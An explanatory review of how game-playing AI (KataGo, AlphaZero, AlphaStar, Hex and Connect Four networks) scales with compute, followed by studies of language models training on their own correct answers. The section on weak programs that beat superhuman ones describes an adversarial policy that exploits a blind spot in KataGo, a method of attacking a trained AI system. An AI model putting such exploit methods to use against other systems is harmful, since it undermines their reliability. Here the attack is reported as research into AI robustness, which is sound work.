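KataGo played like a top amateur after a tenth of its games and like a professional after a tenth of its training time. The remaining 17 days added about 930 Elo points, a lead that predicts winning 99.5% of games. Even a beginner should win that often against a player who moves at random, so the gap between random and professional play must be many times larger than 930 points. The first tenth of the training time therefore supplied most of the rating gain.

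After that, each doubling of training time added a fairly steady amount, about 350 points between the first two rows, 250 between the next two and 300 between the last two. But Wu enlarged the network during training and added GPUs after two days, so these figures are closer to a compute frontier than to the learning curve of one fixed network.

KataGo grew stronger with further training after Wu's run, which used about 513 GPU-days. By 2022, its latest networks had used more than 15,000 GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

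### Why a single run flattens

A network's size can limit how far it improves. Tesauro expected that more units and more games would have kept improving TD-Gammon, and Wu changed to a larger network three times in 19 days. A network's earlier training can also cause a plateau. OpenAI Five, which its developers modified more than twenty times during training, levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached with the same final design. In one of Wu's test runs, strength jumped when a larger network replaced a smaller one, and he suspected that the smaller one had fitted too closely to its early data and never fully recovered.

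The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Each step relies on a random sample of positions, so it is somewhat noisy, and large steps keep moving the weights away from good settings. Smaller steps let the network settle on finer distinctions but slow every later change. Silver and colleagues cut AlphaZero's learning rate three times, from 0.2 to 0.0002. A run that ends with steps a thousandth of their original size will look flat at the end even if the network could still learn more. OpenAI stopped Rerun while it was still improving and before the developers had finished lowering its learning rate.

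Progress also ends once a system plays almost perfectly, as the best Connect Four networks of Neumann and Gros did. Chess systems may be partway to that limit, since most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. In Go, later KataGo networks kept getting stronger with more training, so near-perfect play cannot explain why earlier runs slowed down.

### When the rating rises more than the skill

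Adding up a program's Elo gains over each previous version can overstate how much it has improved. Suppose each new version wins 64% of its games against the one before, which is worth 100 Elo points. After ten new versions the gains total 1,000 points, which predicts that the last version beats the first in 99.7% of games. But if each version won by exploiting habits specific to its predecessor, the last might beat the first only narrowly, or even lose to it, as in rock-paper-scissors.

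Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a self-play program might see only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works well against itself. Earlier researchers had seen such failures in checkers and Go. Tesauro thought backgammon was partly protected because the dice force a program into varied positions.

OpenAI's fixed reference agents guard against this kind of inflation, as do Wu's tests against networks from Leela Zero, another Go project. AlphaZero's ratings came from a tournament between its own versions and one outside program, but the final matches confirmed that it was stronger than its rivals.

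StarCraft is especially prone to cycles because many of its strategies beat some opponents and lose to others. One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against an even mix of all its past versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mix converges to a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. But the agent spends much of its time playing opponents it already beats.

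Vinyals and colleagues built a league of agents. Its three main agents played against themselves and past versions, playing more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Three main exploiters trained only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The researchers regularly reset the exploiters so they would find new attacks.

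The shortened experiments compared this approach with ordinary self-play. Self-play alone reached a test rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for a mix of self-play and games against difficult past versions. The mix did much better in its weakest matchups. Its win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training, was 71%, compared with 46% for self-play alone. Adding main exploiters raised the test rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

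In the full run, the Nash mixture at any time consisted mostly of recent agents, and the main exploiters won less as training went on. Both results suggest that the league was improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. The ladder games against humans do not test for hidden weaknesses, though, because an anonymous opponent who plays AlphaStar once has no chance to study it.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

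KataGo had some protection against narrow self-play. Wu varied the rules and the board size, included a handicap in 5% of games and an unusual opening in another 5%, and had the program explore alternative moves in a small share of positions. He did this mainly to make KataGo useful for analysing amateur games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of about 600 points, yet human amateurs could beat the adversary. It generally played poorly, but it lured KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured, and KataGo apparently didn't detect the danger until it was too late. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use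 it without a computer's help.

Self-play corrects a misjudgment only if the opponent punishes it. When both players are copies of the same network, they share the misjudgment, so neither is likely to set up the position that would expose it. The training data may then contain no game lost because of it, and more training might leave the weakness uncorrected while the program's rating rises.

The researchers found that the core weakness survived even in versions of KataGo that had trained on games against the attack. KataGo can still beat professionals who play normally. Its rating measures its performance against the kinds of opponents in its rating pool, which doesn't include opponents built to exploit it.

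### Longer training or better methods

AlphaGo Zero improved on AlphaGo mostly through a change of method, since it needed no human games and about a sixth as many self-play games as AlphaGo. It later became stronger by training for 40 days instead of three, on about six times as many games, with a network twice as deep.

AlphaZero made the method more general, but not clearly more efficient. It dropped game-specific tuning and the tricks that exploit Go's symmetry. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it still slightly outperforms AlphaGo Zero, but that comparison is with the version trained for three days, and AlphaZero had played about four times as many games to gain its 70-point lead. Silver and colleagues did not try to match AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

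KataGo is the clearest example of a better method reducing the computation needed for self-play training. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it with about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly one-fiftieth as much. KataGo's developer, David Wu, also estimated that it was at least 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, which trained over several years.

To find out how much each improvement contributed to the saving, he removed one at a time in two-day runs and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

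| Improvement | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final owner of each point and the score | 1.65 times as long |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Mixing deep and shallow searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the wasted visits from the training target | 1.25 times |

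Multiplying these factors gives a speed-up of about nine times. Wu thought this was an underestimate because several of the improvements were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended. He attributed some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering.

KataGo mixed deep and shallow searches to address a conflict in AlphaZero's method. A game gives only one win-or-loss label however many moves it contains, so learning to judge positions requires many quick games. Learning to choose moves requires deep searches, because a shallow search rarely finds a better move than the network's first choice. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its moves, trained only on those, and played the others quickly. Training the network to predict who will own each point also helps, because its errors can be traced to specific parts of the board.

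Some of these ideas apply beyond Go. Leela Chess Zero, an open chess project built on AlphaZero's method, already combined information from the whole board in a similar way.

OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch with the final design of OpenAI Five. Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version, a lead of over 670 Elo points. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have started with Rerun, because they arrived at its design through ten months of changes to OpenAI Five.

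## How much playing strength does ten times more training buy?

The programs in the previous section changed size, hardware and method as they trained, so we cannot tell from their ratings how much of the gain came from computation alone. The compute frontier is a better guide. In several games it is close to a straight line on a plot of Elo rating against the logarithm of training compute. Its slope, the number of rating points gained from a tenfold increase in compute, differs a good deal between games.

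### Hex

Jones varied his Hex networks from a single layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. All the training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards. On every board size the frontier has the same three parts: a flat stretch at the level of random play, a straight climb, and a second flat stretch at perfect play. One formula describes the climb on all the boards:

rating = 510 × log10(compute) − 430 × (board width) − 4,400,

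where perfect play has a rating of zero. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 500 points. Each extra row and column takes away 430 points, and winning them back takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute. By this formula, perfect play needs about 10^11 operations on a 3×3 board and 10^16 on a 9×9 board.

Jones also reports that the compute needed to do any better than random play rises fourfold with each step up in board size. His published parameters imply only about a twofold rise, so the fourfold figure is less reliable than the other two.

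Playing strength rose without sudden jumps that might mark the discovery of a key idea. When Jones fitted the formula to small boards only, it predicted the frontiers on larger ones, and the errors shrank quickly as he added boards to the fit. If the pattern continued, perfect play on an 11×11 board would take about 50 times as much training as on 9×9.

The slope depends somewhat on the rating method. Jones worried that rock-paper-scissors cycles had distorted his ratings, so he rated every network again by its games against a single top player. The frontier became noisier but kept its shape, and the fitted slope rose to 600.

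A player can also use compute during the game, by searching more positions before each move. Jones trained with searches of 64 positions, then tested the finished 9×9 networks with searches of 1 to 512. More search raised the rating along an S-shaped curve that levelled off. Over much of the range, a player with ten times the training compute could play as well with about a fifteenth of the search compute.

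Jones was surprised that training and search were so nearly interchangeable, because he had expected search during play to need much less compute. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. Training happens only once, though, while search is repeated at every move, so heavy training saves more compute the more games the player plays.

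### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles on a board whose quadrants rotate after each move. They repeated every run six times and rated pools of 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. In both games, playing strength rose as compute to the power 0.55, so ten times more compute added 220 Elo points. This held until the networks were playing almost perfectly.

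They also measured strength against network size, training each network until it stopped improving. Strength rose as size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. If strength grows as size^0.88 and also as compute^0.55, the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a network about four times as large, and the sizes of the networks on the frontier matched this prediction.

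AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fall far below that line. If the same rule held for Go, chess and shogi, networks up to a hundred times larger would have reached a higher rating with the same training compute. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this because those games are much bigger and the programs used a different kind of network. Smaller networks also run faster, which matters when each move has a time limit.

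Neumann and Gros checked whether games among similar players had inflated the ratings. They weakened a perfect Connect Four solver by different amounts and rated the networks only on their games against these versions. Strength grew with network size at almost the same rate as before.

### Converting the slopes

Dividing by 400, as before, turns Jones's slope of 500 points into a scaling exponent of 1.25 and the 220 points for Connect Four into 0.55. The cost of a given gain follows from the slope as well:

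factor in compute = 10^(rating gain / slope).

Gaining 400 Elo points, which makes a player ten times as strong, takes about 6 times as much compute in Hex (10^(400/500)) and about 66 times as much in Connect Four (10^(400/220)). Jones's alternative slope of 600 points per tenfold increase in compute would lower the Hex figure to about 5.

The table applies the same conversion to all the measured slopes. Starpilot and Craftax are video games, and Oware is a board game in which players sow and capture seeds. The Oware figure is rough because the largest networks did not train properly.

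| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Scaling exponent | Expected score against a player trained with a tenth of the compute | Compute needed for 400 more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 95% | 6 times |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 80% | 46 times |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 78% | 61 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 78% | 66 times |
| Oware | 148 | 0.37 | 70% | about 500 times |

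KataGo's compute rose by more than its training time did over its last 17 days, so its gain in that period is weak evidence that playing strength rises more steeply with training than it does in Hex.

Steady gains in playing strength matter less and less to someone who only wants to beat a particular opponent. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that playing strength can grow without limit in a game that leaves room for improvement, while the win rate against any fixed opponent cannot pass 100%. Chess programs may keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of compute, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. Against an equal opponent, the first 400 Elo points raise the expected score from 50% to 91%, the next 400 to 99%, and another 400 to 99.9%. In Connect Four, each of those steps would take 66 times as much training as the one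 before, if the game left enough room for improvement.

### Rating players that never meet

The Starpilot and Craftax slopes come from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. Both games have a single player, so the networks learned from their own experience but not from self-play. In Starpilot the player pilots a spaceship and shoots at enemies, and in Craftax the player explores a world with a series of dungeon levels. The networks learned by reinforcement learning without tree search.

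Raw scores were a poor measure because the points a game awards do not rise smoothly as play improves, so Zheng and colleagues converted them into Elo ratings. They ran every trained network on the same 1,024 versions of a game. For each pair of networks, they counted a win for the one with the higher score on each version and half a win each for a tie. They then fitted ratings to these results, with random play set at zero.

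Unlike the ratings in Hex or Connect Four, this rating involves no opponent that reacts to a network or exploits its weaknesses. A network that scored one point more than another on every version would win all 1,024 comparisons, however little that point mattered in the game. Craftax's 224 may therefore be close to Connect Four's 220 only by coincidence.

Zheng and colleagues tested their predictions, which is the study's main strength. They fitted their formulas to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations, then trained at 10^18 and 10^19 to see whether the formulas held.

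| Game | Compute (operations) | Predicted Elo | Best or achieved Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 100 times the largest budget in the fit, both predictions were about 80 points too high. That error is fairly small for such a long extrapolation, and predictions of the raw score were much less accurate. But the gains may also be starting to slow. With the network sizes that the formulas recommended, the rating rose between 10^18 and 10^19 operations by only about 123 points in Craftax, roughly half of what the slope predicts, and by about 210 points in Starpilot. One tenfold step is too little data to distinguish a slowdown from noise.

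The largest Craftax run scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark using 135 billion frames of play. The best previously published result was 20.6%, from a system that used 4 billion frames.

### Ray interference

In Craftax, the best network size fell over one range of budgets as the budget grew. The larger of two networks did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues connect this reversal to ray interference, a problem in reinforcement learning that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues described in *Ray Interference* (2019).

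Ray interference requires two conditions. One is that the network's own performance determines what it can learn from. Suppose a network picks the right action in some situation with probability J and is rewarded only when it does. While J is small, rewarded examples are rare, and in the simplest case the push towards the right action is proportional to J(1 − J). Training on the correct answers gives a push proportional to 1 − J, which is a hundred times stronger at J = 0.01.

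The other ingredient is a conflict between skills that share weights. Schaul and colleagues analysed a network that faces two situations, each with a different right action. One of its weights favours the same action in both, so whatever makes the network better at one situation tends to make it worse at the other. The probabilities of acting correctly, J1 and J2, then change at the rates

change in J1 = 2[J1(1 − J1)]² − J1(1 − J1) × J2(1 − J2),

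change in J2 = 2[J2(1 − J2)]² − J1(1 − J1) × J2(1 − J2).

If J1 is 0.1 and J2 is 0.5, J2 rises at about 0.10 while J1 falls at about 0.006, so the network learns the second situation at the expense of the first. Once it has nearly mastered the second, that skill stops dominating, and the network can start on the first. By then J1 is tiny, so rewarded examples are very rare and learning almost stops. Total performance then appears to plateau, although the network can still improve.

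About a fifth of the simulated runs that began with poor performance hit an extremely flat plateau. With eight situations instead of two, the learning curves looked like staircases, and each step took much longer than the one before. The long plateaus went away when Schaul and colleagues removed either cause, for example by giving each situation its own network or by collecting the data with random actions. They stress that plateaus are far from universal in reinforcement learning. Expert iteration should be less prone to them because its search supplies a better move to imitate at each position, though the network's own play still determines which positions come up.

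In Craftax the two skills are fighting and finding the way into the dungeon. On most levels the player must defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens, but on the first level the door is always open. Fighting is easier to learn than reaching that first door, which is inside a mountain, so the networks learned to fight first. At around 3 × 10^14 operations they began to enter the dungeon, and their success at fighting fell.

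Zheng and colleagues suggest that the networks were replacing one skill with another, so they did not need a larger network's extra capacity. A smaller network needs less compute per frame, so it can train on more frames with the same compute, which would explain why it overtook the larger one. The measured success rates fit this account, but Zheng and colleagues present it as a conjecture. The control experiments that Schaul and colleagues recommend, such as changing the network's structure or holding its training data fixed, would test it more directly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a smooth global trend can hide local reversals, and that no single law is likely to hold for every environment.

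### Why strength might follow a power law

Jones offers a toy model, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, the highest of all n + m is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins with probability

n / (n + m).

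This is the formula behind the Elo rating, with the number of draws as playing strength. Fogelson and colleagues describe a similar lottery, which they credit to the philosopher Toby Ord, where each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength and drawing one ticket decides the game. In Hex, this would mean that training gives a player a number of strategies proportional to its compute, and the player with the best strategy wins.

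In this model, doubling the compute doubles the strength, so the exponent is exactly 1 and the slope is 400 points per tenfold increase, whatever distribution the numbers come from. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, uses this slope as a reference line. A steeper slope means that extra compute helps more than a proportional increase in independent attempts would, and a shallower one means that it helps less. Hex, at 500 points, is above the line. Connect Four is below it, because ten times the compute has the same effect as only about 3.5 times as many attempts.

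Jones wrote that doubling a player's compute lets it win about two games in three, as in the toy model. But Neumann and Gros note that this implies an exponent of 1, while Jones's fitted slope gives about 1.3, or a win rate of roughly 70%. Jones treats the resemblance as a lucky coincidence until it also appears in other games, which it so far has not. The model predicts the same slope for every game, so it can't explain why the slopes for Hex and Connect Four differ so much.

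The difference may come partly from how the experiments were run. Jones varied the depth and width of his networks together and adapted his training method to small boards. Neumann and Gros varied only the width and deliberately left most settings at their defaults. They warn that better tuning could change their exponents, as it did in research on language models. The slopes in the table may therefore depend on the training set-up as well as the game.

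Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for a cause in the games. Under Zipf's law, first known from language, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank in a list from the most common word to the rarest. Board positions in AlphaZero's games follow a similar rule, except that the rank is raised to a power between about 0.8 and 1.

Simple counting explains most of this. Suppose a game always offers seven moves, the players choose at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After one move there are 7 possible positions, and each occurs in one game in 7. After two moves there are 49, and each occurs in one game in 49. A position's rank is roughly the number of positions possible at its stage, so its frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. In this toy game the frequencies fall in steps,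 which the rules of real games smooth into a line.

Neumann and Gros connect this pattern to a theory that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed for language models. In it, a task consists of many small skills whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and each skill takes up a fixed amount of a network's capacity. A network learns the most common skills first, so a larger network also learns rarer ones. These small, separate gains add up to a smooth power law. If a skill's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^a, the remaining error is proportional to 1/size^(a − 1), where size is the size of the network.

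In Connect Four, larger AlphaZero networks predicted the final result better than smaller ones, and predictions were better for common positions than for rare ones. The networks' accuracy was highest on the most common positions, which is surprising because these come from the opening, where a conventional solver takes by far the longest to work out the result. How often a position came up seems to have mattered more than how hard it was.

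In another experiment, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the trained players chose their moves. Reducing the randomness changed both the distribution of positions and the exponent linking strength to network size. The quality of individual moves stayed constant over the range they compared, so they conclude that the distribution caused the change in the exponent. However, they varied only the test games, not the networks' training.

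The theory only partly carries over to games. Neumann and Gros measured exponents of 1 or slightly below for positions, and with those values Michaud's formula predicts no improvement with size. Positions are also not separate skills, since what a network learns about one helps with similar ones. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that nobody yet has a full model that derives Elo ratings from the frequency of positions.

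### Games in which larger networks got worse

In Oware and Checkers, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The networks had not reached perfect play, because Oware networks trained with different settings earned higher ratings. Limited capacity cannot explain the decline either, because a larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can.

In their first paper, Neumann and Gros suspected that the input format caused the problem. Their Oware networks received the number of seeds in each pit as whole numbers, while the Connect Four and Pentago networks received grids of zeros and ones. Large networks also failed on a toy problem with non-binary inputs, but they trained well on it once the researchers restored AlphaGo Zero's test of each new network against the current one.

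The later paper points to how the number of possible positions changes during a game. Connect Four starts with an empty board and fills up, so the number of possible positions keeps growing and late positions rarely repeat. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces, so the number grows and then shrinks. For example, two kings on a Checkers board can stand in only 992 arrangements, and many games end in one of them. These endgame positions therefore come up about as often as opening positions. In Oware, the hundred or so most common positions are all openings, but a little further down the ranking, more than 80% are endgames.

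Neumann and Gros found that small Oware networks predicted openings well and endgames badly, with errors up to ten times as large. The biggest networks did better on endgames and worse on openings. That is a bad trade, because a search can usually solve an endgame with few pieces without the network, but it needs the network's judgment in the opening. During training, the largest network's opening errors shrank and then grew, while its endgame errors kept shrinking.

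Their proposed explanation starts with how the results of training games change as the players improve. An opening that leads to a draw between weak players may be a win for the first player between strong ones, so the network has to relearn its judgment of openings. The result of an endgame hardly depends on skill, so its knowledge of endgames stays correct. Earlier research had found that changing what a network is trained to predict can leave some of its neurons inactive, which reduces its capacity.

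A small network has learned little besides openings, so if it forgets them, its errors become large and it has to learn them again. A large network has also learned thousands of endgames, which keep its total error low even if it forgets the openings. To relearn them, it would have to give up some accuracy on endgames, and training may never push it to do so.

Neumann and Gros tested this explanation by removing late positions from the Oware training data, but this did not solve the problem, so the test did not confirm it. They suggest that the skills large networks concentrate on may overlap only partly with late positions. Their analysis also leaves out positions that occurred only once in training, which make up most of the distinct positions. In Checkers, the shift from openings to endgames is more gradual, so it is harder to tell whether the same thing happened there.

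## How much do language models gain from training on their own correct answers?

In published experiments, a language model that practises on problems written by people and trains on its own correct answers usually gains most in the first round or two. After that the gains shrink, and in some experiments the model gets worse. Such a model has a fixed set of problems unless it also writes its own, and it learns mostly from the ones it solves, whereas a self-play program can always generate new games.

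### STaR and ReST-EM

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the best-known version of self-taught reasoning, in 2022. It needs only problems with known answers and a handful of worked solutions.

1. The model reads the worked solutions as examples, then writes its own solution to each problem, with the reasoning first and the answer last.
2. The program keeps every solution whose final answer matches the known one.
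3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program supplies the correct answer as a hint and asks for the reasoning again. If the new reasoning ends at that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, so the solution looks unaided in the training data.
4. The original model trains on everything the program kept, and the retrained model writes the solutions for the next round.

The hint lets failed problems contribute to training, but a model that has seen the answer can write reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

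ReST-EM, which Avi Singh and colleagues published in 2023, does not use the hint. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and the program keeps all the correct ones. The extra attempts partly replace the hint, because one of them may solve a problem that the model usually fails.

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reran STaR and ReST-EM on three open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Each model first trained on 1,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and then wrote its own solutions to the remaining problems. The STaR runs used one solution per problem and no hint, and the ReST-EM runs used ten. The table gives the three models' average pass rates on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MedQA (questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam).

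| Method and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, maths | 75.0% | 79.8% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| ReST-EM, maths | 75.0% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 83.7% |
| STaR, medicine | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| ReST-EM, medicine | 49.9% | 53.7% | 54.8% | 55.7% |

Averaged over both tests, ReST-EM gained 4.7 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third. STaR gained nothing on medicine.

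A single round of training was enough for most of ReST-EM's gain. In a control, the starting model wrote all thirty solutions per problem at once, and training on the correct ones raised the average pass rate by 5.0 points. Three rounds with ten solutions per problem raised it by 7.3 points, so retraining between batches added 2.3 points.

A model's own solutions can be better training material than a stronger model's. In maths, training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all the problems gave 81.2%, and ReST-EM scored 2.5 points higher. In medicine, DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave 59.8%, and ReST-EM scored 4 points lower. ReST-EM had the advantage of more solutions to train on, with about 54,000 in its last round compared with about 8,000 from DeepSeek-R1.

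But the loop also depended on DeepSeek-R1's help at the start. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 1,000 starting solutions, one round of ReST-EM raised the 3-billion-weight model's score on medicine by 6.2 points. When the model wrote them itself, after seeing three examples from DeepSeek-R1, a round of ReST-EM gained only 1.1 points, and a round of STaR lost 1.2. This second setup is the closest to the original STaR, which starts from a handful of examples.

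### What happens in later rounds

Zhong and colleagues also extended the medical experiment to five rounds with their smallest model. With both STaR and ReST-EM, scores rose through round 3 and then declined at some point in the last two rounds. This result comes from one small model on one test of 1,273 questions, where the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger set of experiments, reported in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*. They trained two models, which read both images and text, for five rounds on 7,980 maths problems, many with diagrams. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL, which has 7 billion weights, rose from 23.7% to 42.8% with eight attempts per problem. Most of the improvement came early, and scores then levelled off or dipped.

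More attempts per problem helped the model reach its best score sooner but did not raise that score. After one round, a model given 16 attempts per problem was 3.9 points ahead of one given four, but after five rounds it was 0.4 points behind.

As in the experiment of Zhong and colleagues, spreading the attempts over several rounds helped. With the other model, InternVL2.5, Guo and colleagues compared 40 attempts per problem from the starting model with eight attempts per problem in each of five rounds. The model trained on correct solutions from the five rounds scored 65.0% on problems like those in training, while the model trained on the single batch scored 59.1%. On two other tests, the five-round model scored 1.7 points lower on one and 0.4 points higher on the other.

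### Why the training data gets easier

The main explanation for these ceilings is a bias in what the verifier lets through. Each correct solution becomes a training example, so a problem the model solves nine times in ten supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves once in ten. For any group of problems,

share of training data = share of problems × (group's pass rate / average pass rate).

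Suppose a model solves 500 easy problems 90% of the time and 500 hard ones 10% of the time. Ten attempts at each problem give 4,500 correct solutions to easy problems and 500 to hard ones, so the hard problems are half the problems but only a tenth of the training data. If training on this data makes the model slightly better at easy problems and slightly worse at hard ones, the next rounds might look like this.

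| Model | Easy pass rate | Hard pass rate | Average | Hard problems' share of its correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 96% | 8% | 52% | 7.7% |
| After round 2 | 98% | 6% | 52% | 5.8% |
| After round 3 | 99% | 4% | 51.5% | 3.9% |

The average rises, levels off and then falls, even though the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. This assumes that the pass rate on hard problems falls. The hard problems' share would also shrink if their pass rate rose by a smaller factor than the pass rate on easy ones. The hard problems' share would grow if practice on easy problems helped a great deal with hard ones.

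In the experiments on image problems, hard problems made up a smaller share of the model's correct solutions than of the original collection. Guo and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, which were fairly evenly represented in the original collection. Among the correct solutions, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest 1.5%. From round to round, the share of the data from problems the model always solved grew, while the share from problems it solved once in four attempts fell.

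The solutions also became shorter, which suggests why the model might get worse at hard problems. In the first round, harder problems had longer solutions. By the fifth round, solutions to the hardest problems had shrunk by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens (words or parts of words), and were the shortest. Easy problems need little reasoning, so a model that trains mostly on them may write too little on hard ones.

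Zhong and colleagues found a similar imbalance in medicine. Even their largest model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of roughly 8,300 questions. They also blame repetitive reasoning. A model trained on its most repetitive correct solutions was less accurate and wrote longer answers than one trained on randomly chosen correct solutions.

### What rebalancing gained

The simplest remedies change only how often each solution appears. In the example above, keeping at most two solutions per problem would raise the hard problems' share from 10% to about 31%. Repeating solutions until every solved problem appears equally often would raise it to about 39%. Neither helps with the roughly one-third of hard problems that the model fails on all ten attempts.

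Guo and colleagues tried both methods and two others that generate new solutions. One makes extra attempts at each problem in proportion to how often the model failed it. The other starts the model partway through a successful solution and lets it finish, which gives it more practice on problems it rarely solves. Repetition cut the share of the data from the easiest level from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the share from the hardest level from 1.5% to 6.6%.

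The paper's main reported gain is 3.86 points over the ordinary loop, which matches the average advantage of the best method in each of four settings on problems like those used for training. Averaged over all three tests, the best method's advantage was about 2.3 points, and two of the four methods did worse than the ordinary loop in one setting. Repetition alone was the best method for InternVL2.5 with 16 attempts, raising the score on problems like those used for training from 66.8% to 71.6%. Repetition needs no new solutions, so the mixture of problems very likely affects the results.

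Zhong and colleagues try to recover training data from failed attempts. Their method, HSIR, searches a failed solution for a point where the model had already stated the right answer, cuts the reasoning there, and has the model answer immediately. For nearly 70% of the questions that the model failed in all ten attempts, at least one attempt contained such a point.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a MedQA question has four options and a long, wavering solution may mention several of them. In one of the paper's examples of rescued reasoning, the model argues for a drug that isn't option D, then ends by supposing that the answer is "perhaps" D. Like STaR's hint, the method uses the known answer to decide what counts as good reasoning.

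Even so, the rescued solutions helped. After one round, the smallest model scored 44.5% on medicine with them and 41.6% without them. A variant that gave the model the correct answer as a guide, much like STaR's hint, also scored 41.6%, so the hint did not help there.

The full method also discards repetitive solutions. After three rounds it averaged 71.3% over both tests, compared with 69.7% for ReST-EM. In the five-round experiment its score kept rising while ReST-EM's fell, but its gains shrank, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign of an upper limit. Rebalancing appears to raise that limit and to prevent or delay the decline.

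### A theory of the ceiling

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of accepted solutions to derive a limit on how much a model can improve. With unlimited accepted solutions and a perfect verifier, one round would be enough, because the retrained model would reproduce the distribution of accepted solutions, all of which are correct. Real rounds have limited data, and the error from learning on N examples shrinks only as 1/√N.

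A better model has more of its solutions accepted, so it trains on more data, which makes the next model better still. For a loop that tries each question once per round, the resulting guarantee is roughly

next pass rate ≥ 1 − γ − A / √(current pass rate).

Here γ is the share of questions that the model solves much less often than the average question. The term A is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions per round, so quadrupling the questions halves it. This version omits a small correction for chance variation in how many solutions pass.

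With the illustrative values γ = 0.05 and A = 0.2, a model that starts at a pass rate of 0.10 has guaranteed rates of 0.32, 0.60, 0.69 and 0.71 after the next four rounds of training. A tenth of the questions yield training data in the first round, about a third in the second, and more than half in the third. After that the amount of data can't grow much, so the guarantee levels off at about 0.71.

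The guarantee also depends on the starting point. Starting from 0.04, too few solutions pass for the formula to guarantee anything. Starting from 0.85, it guarantees only 0.73, so the model may get worse. With four times as many questions, the ceiling rises to about 0.84 and the lowest useful starting point falls from about 0.05 to about 0.01.

These are lower bounds, so a real model may do better. Liu and colleagues tested the pattern by training six models for three rounds on GSM8K and on easy questions from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated school problems.

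| Model (billions of weights) | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, after 3 rounds | DeepMind Mathematics, start | DeepMind Mathematics, after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (1) | 3.0% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 6.1% | 5.6% | 37.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 10.4% | 13.6% | 55.9% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 18.1% | 20.2% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 27.5% | 30.7% | 85.1% | 92.8% |
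| Qwen3 (32) | 38.6% | 43.8% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

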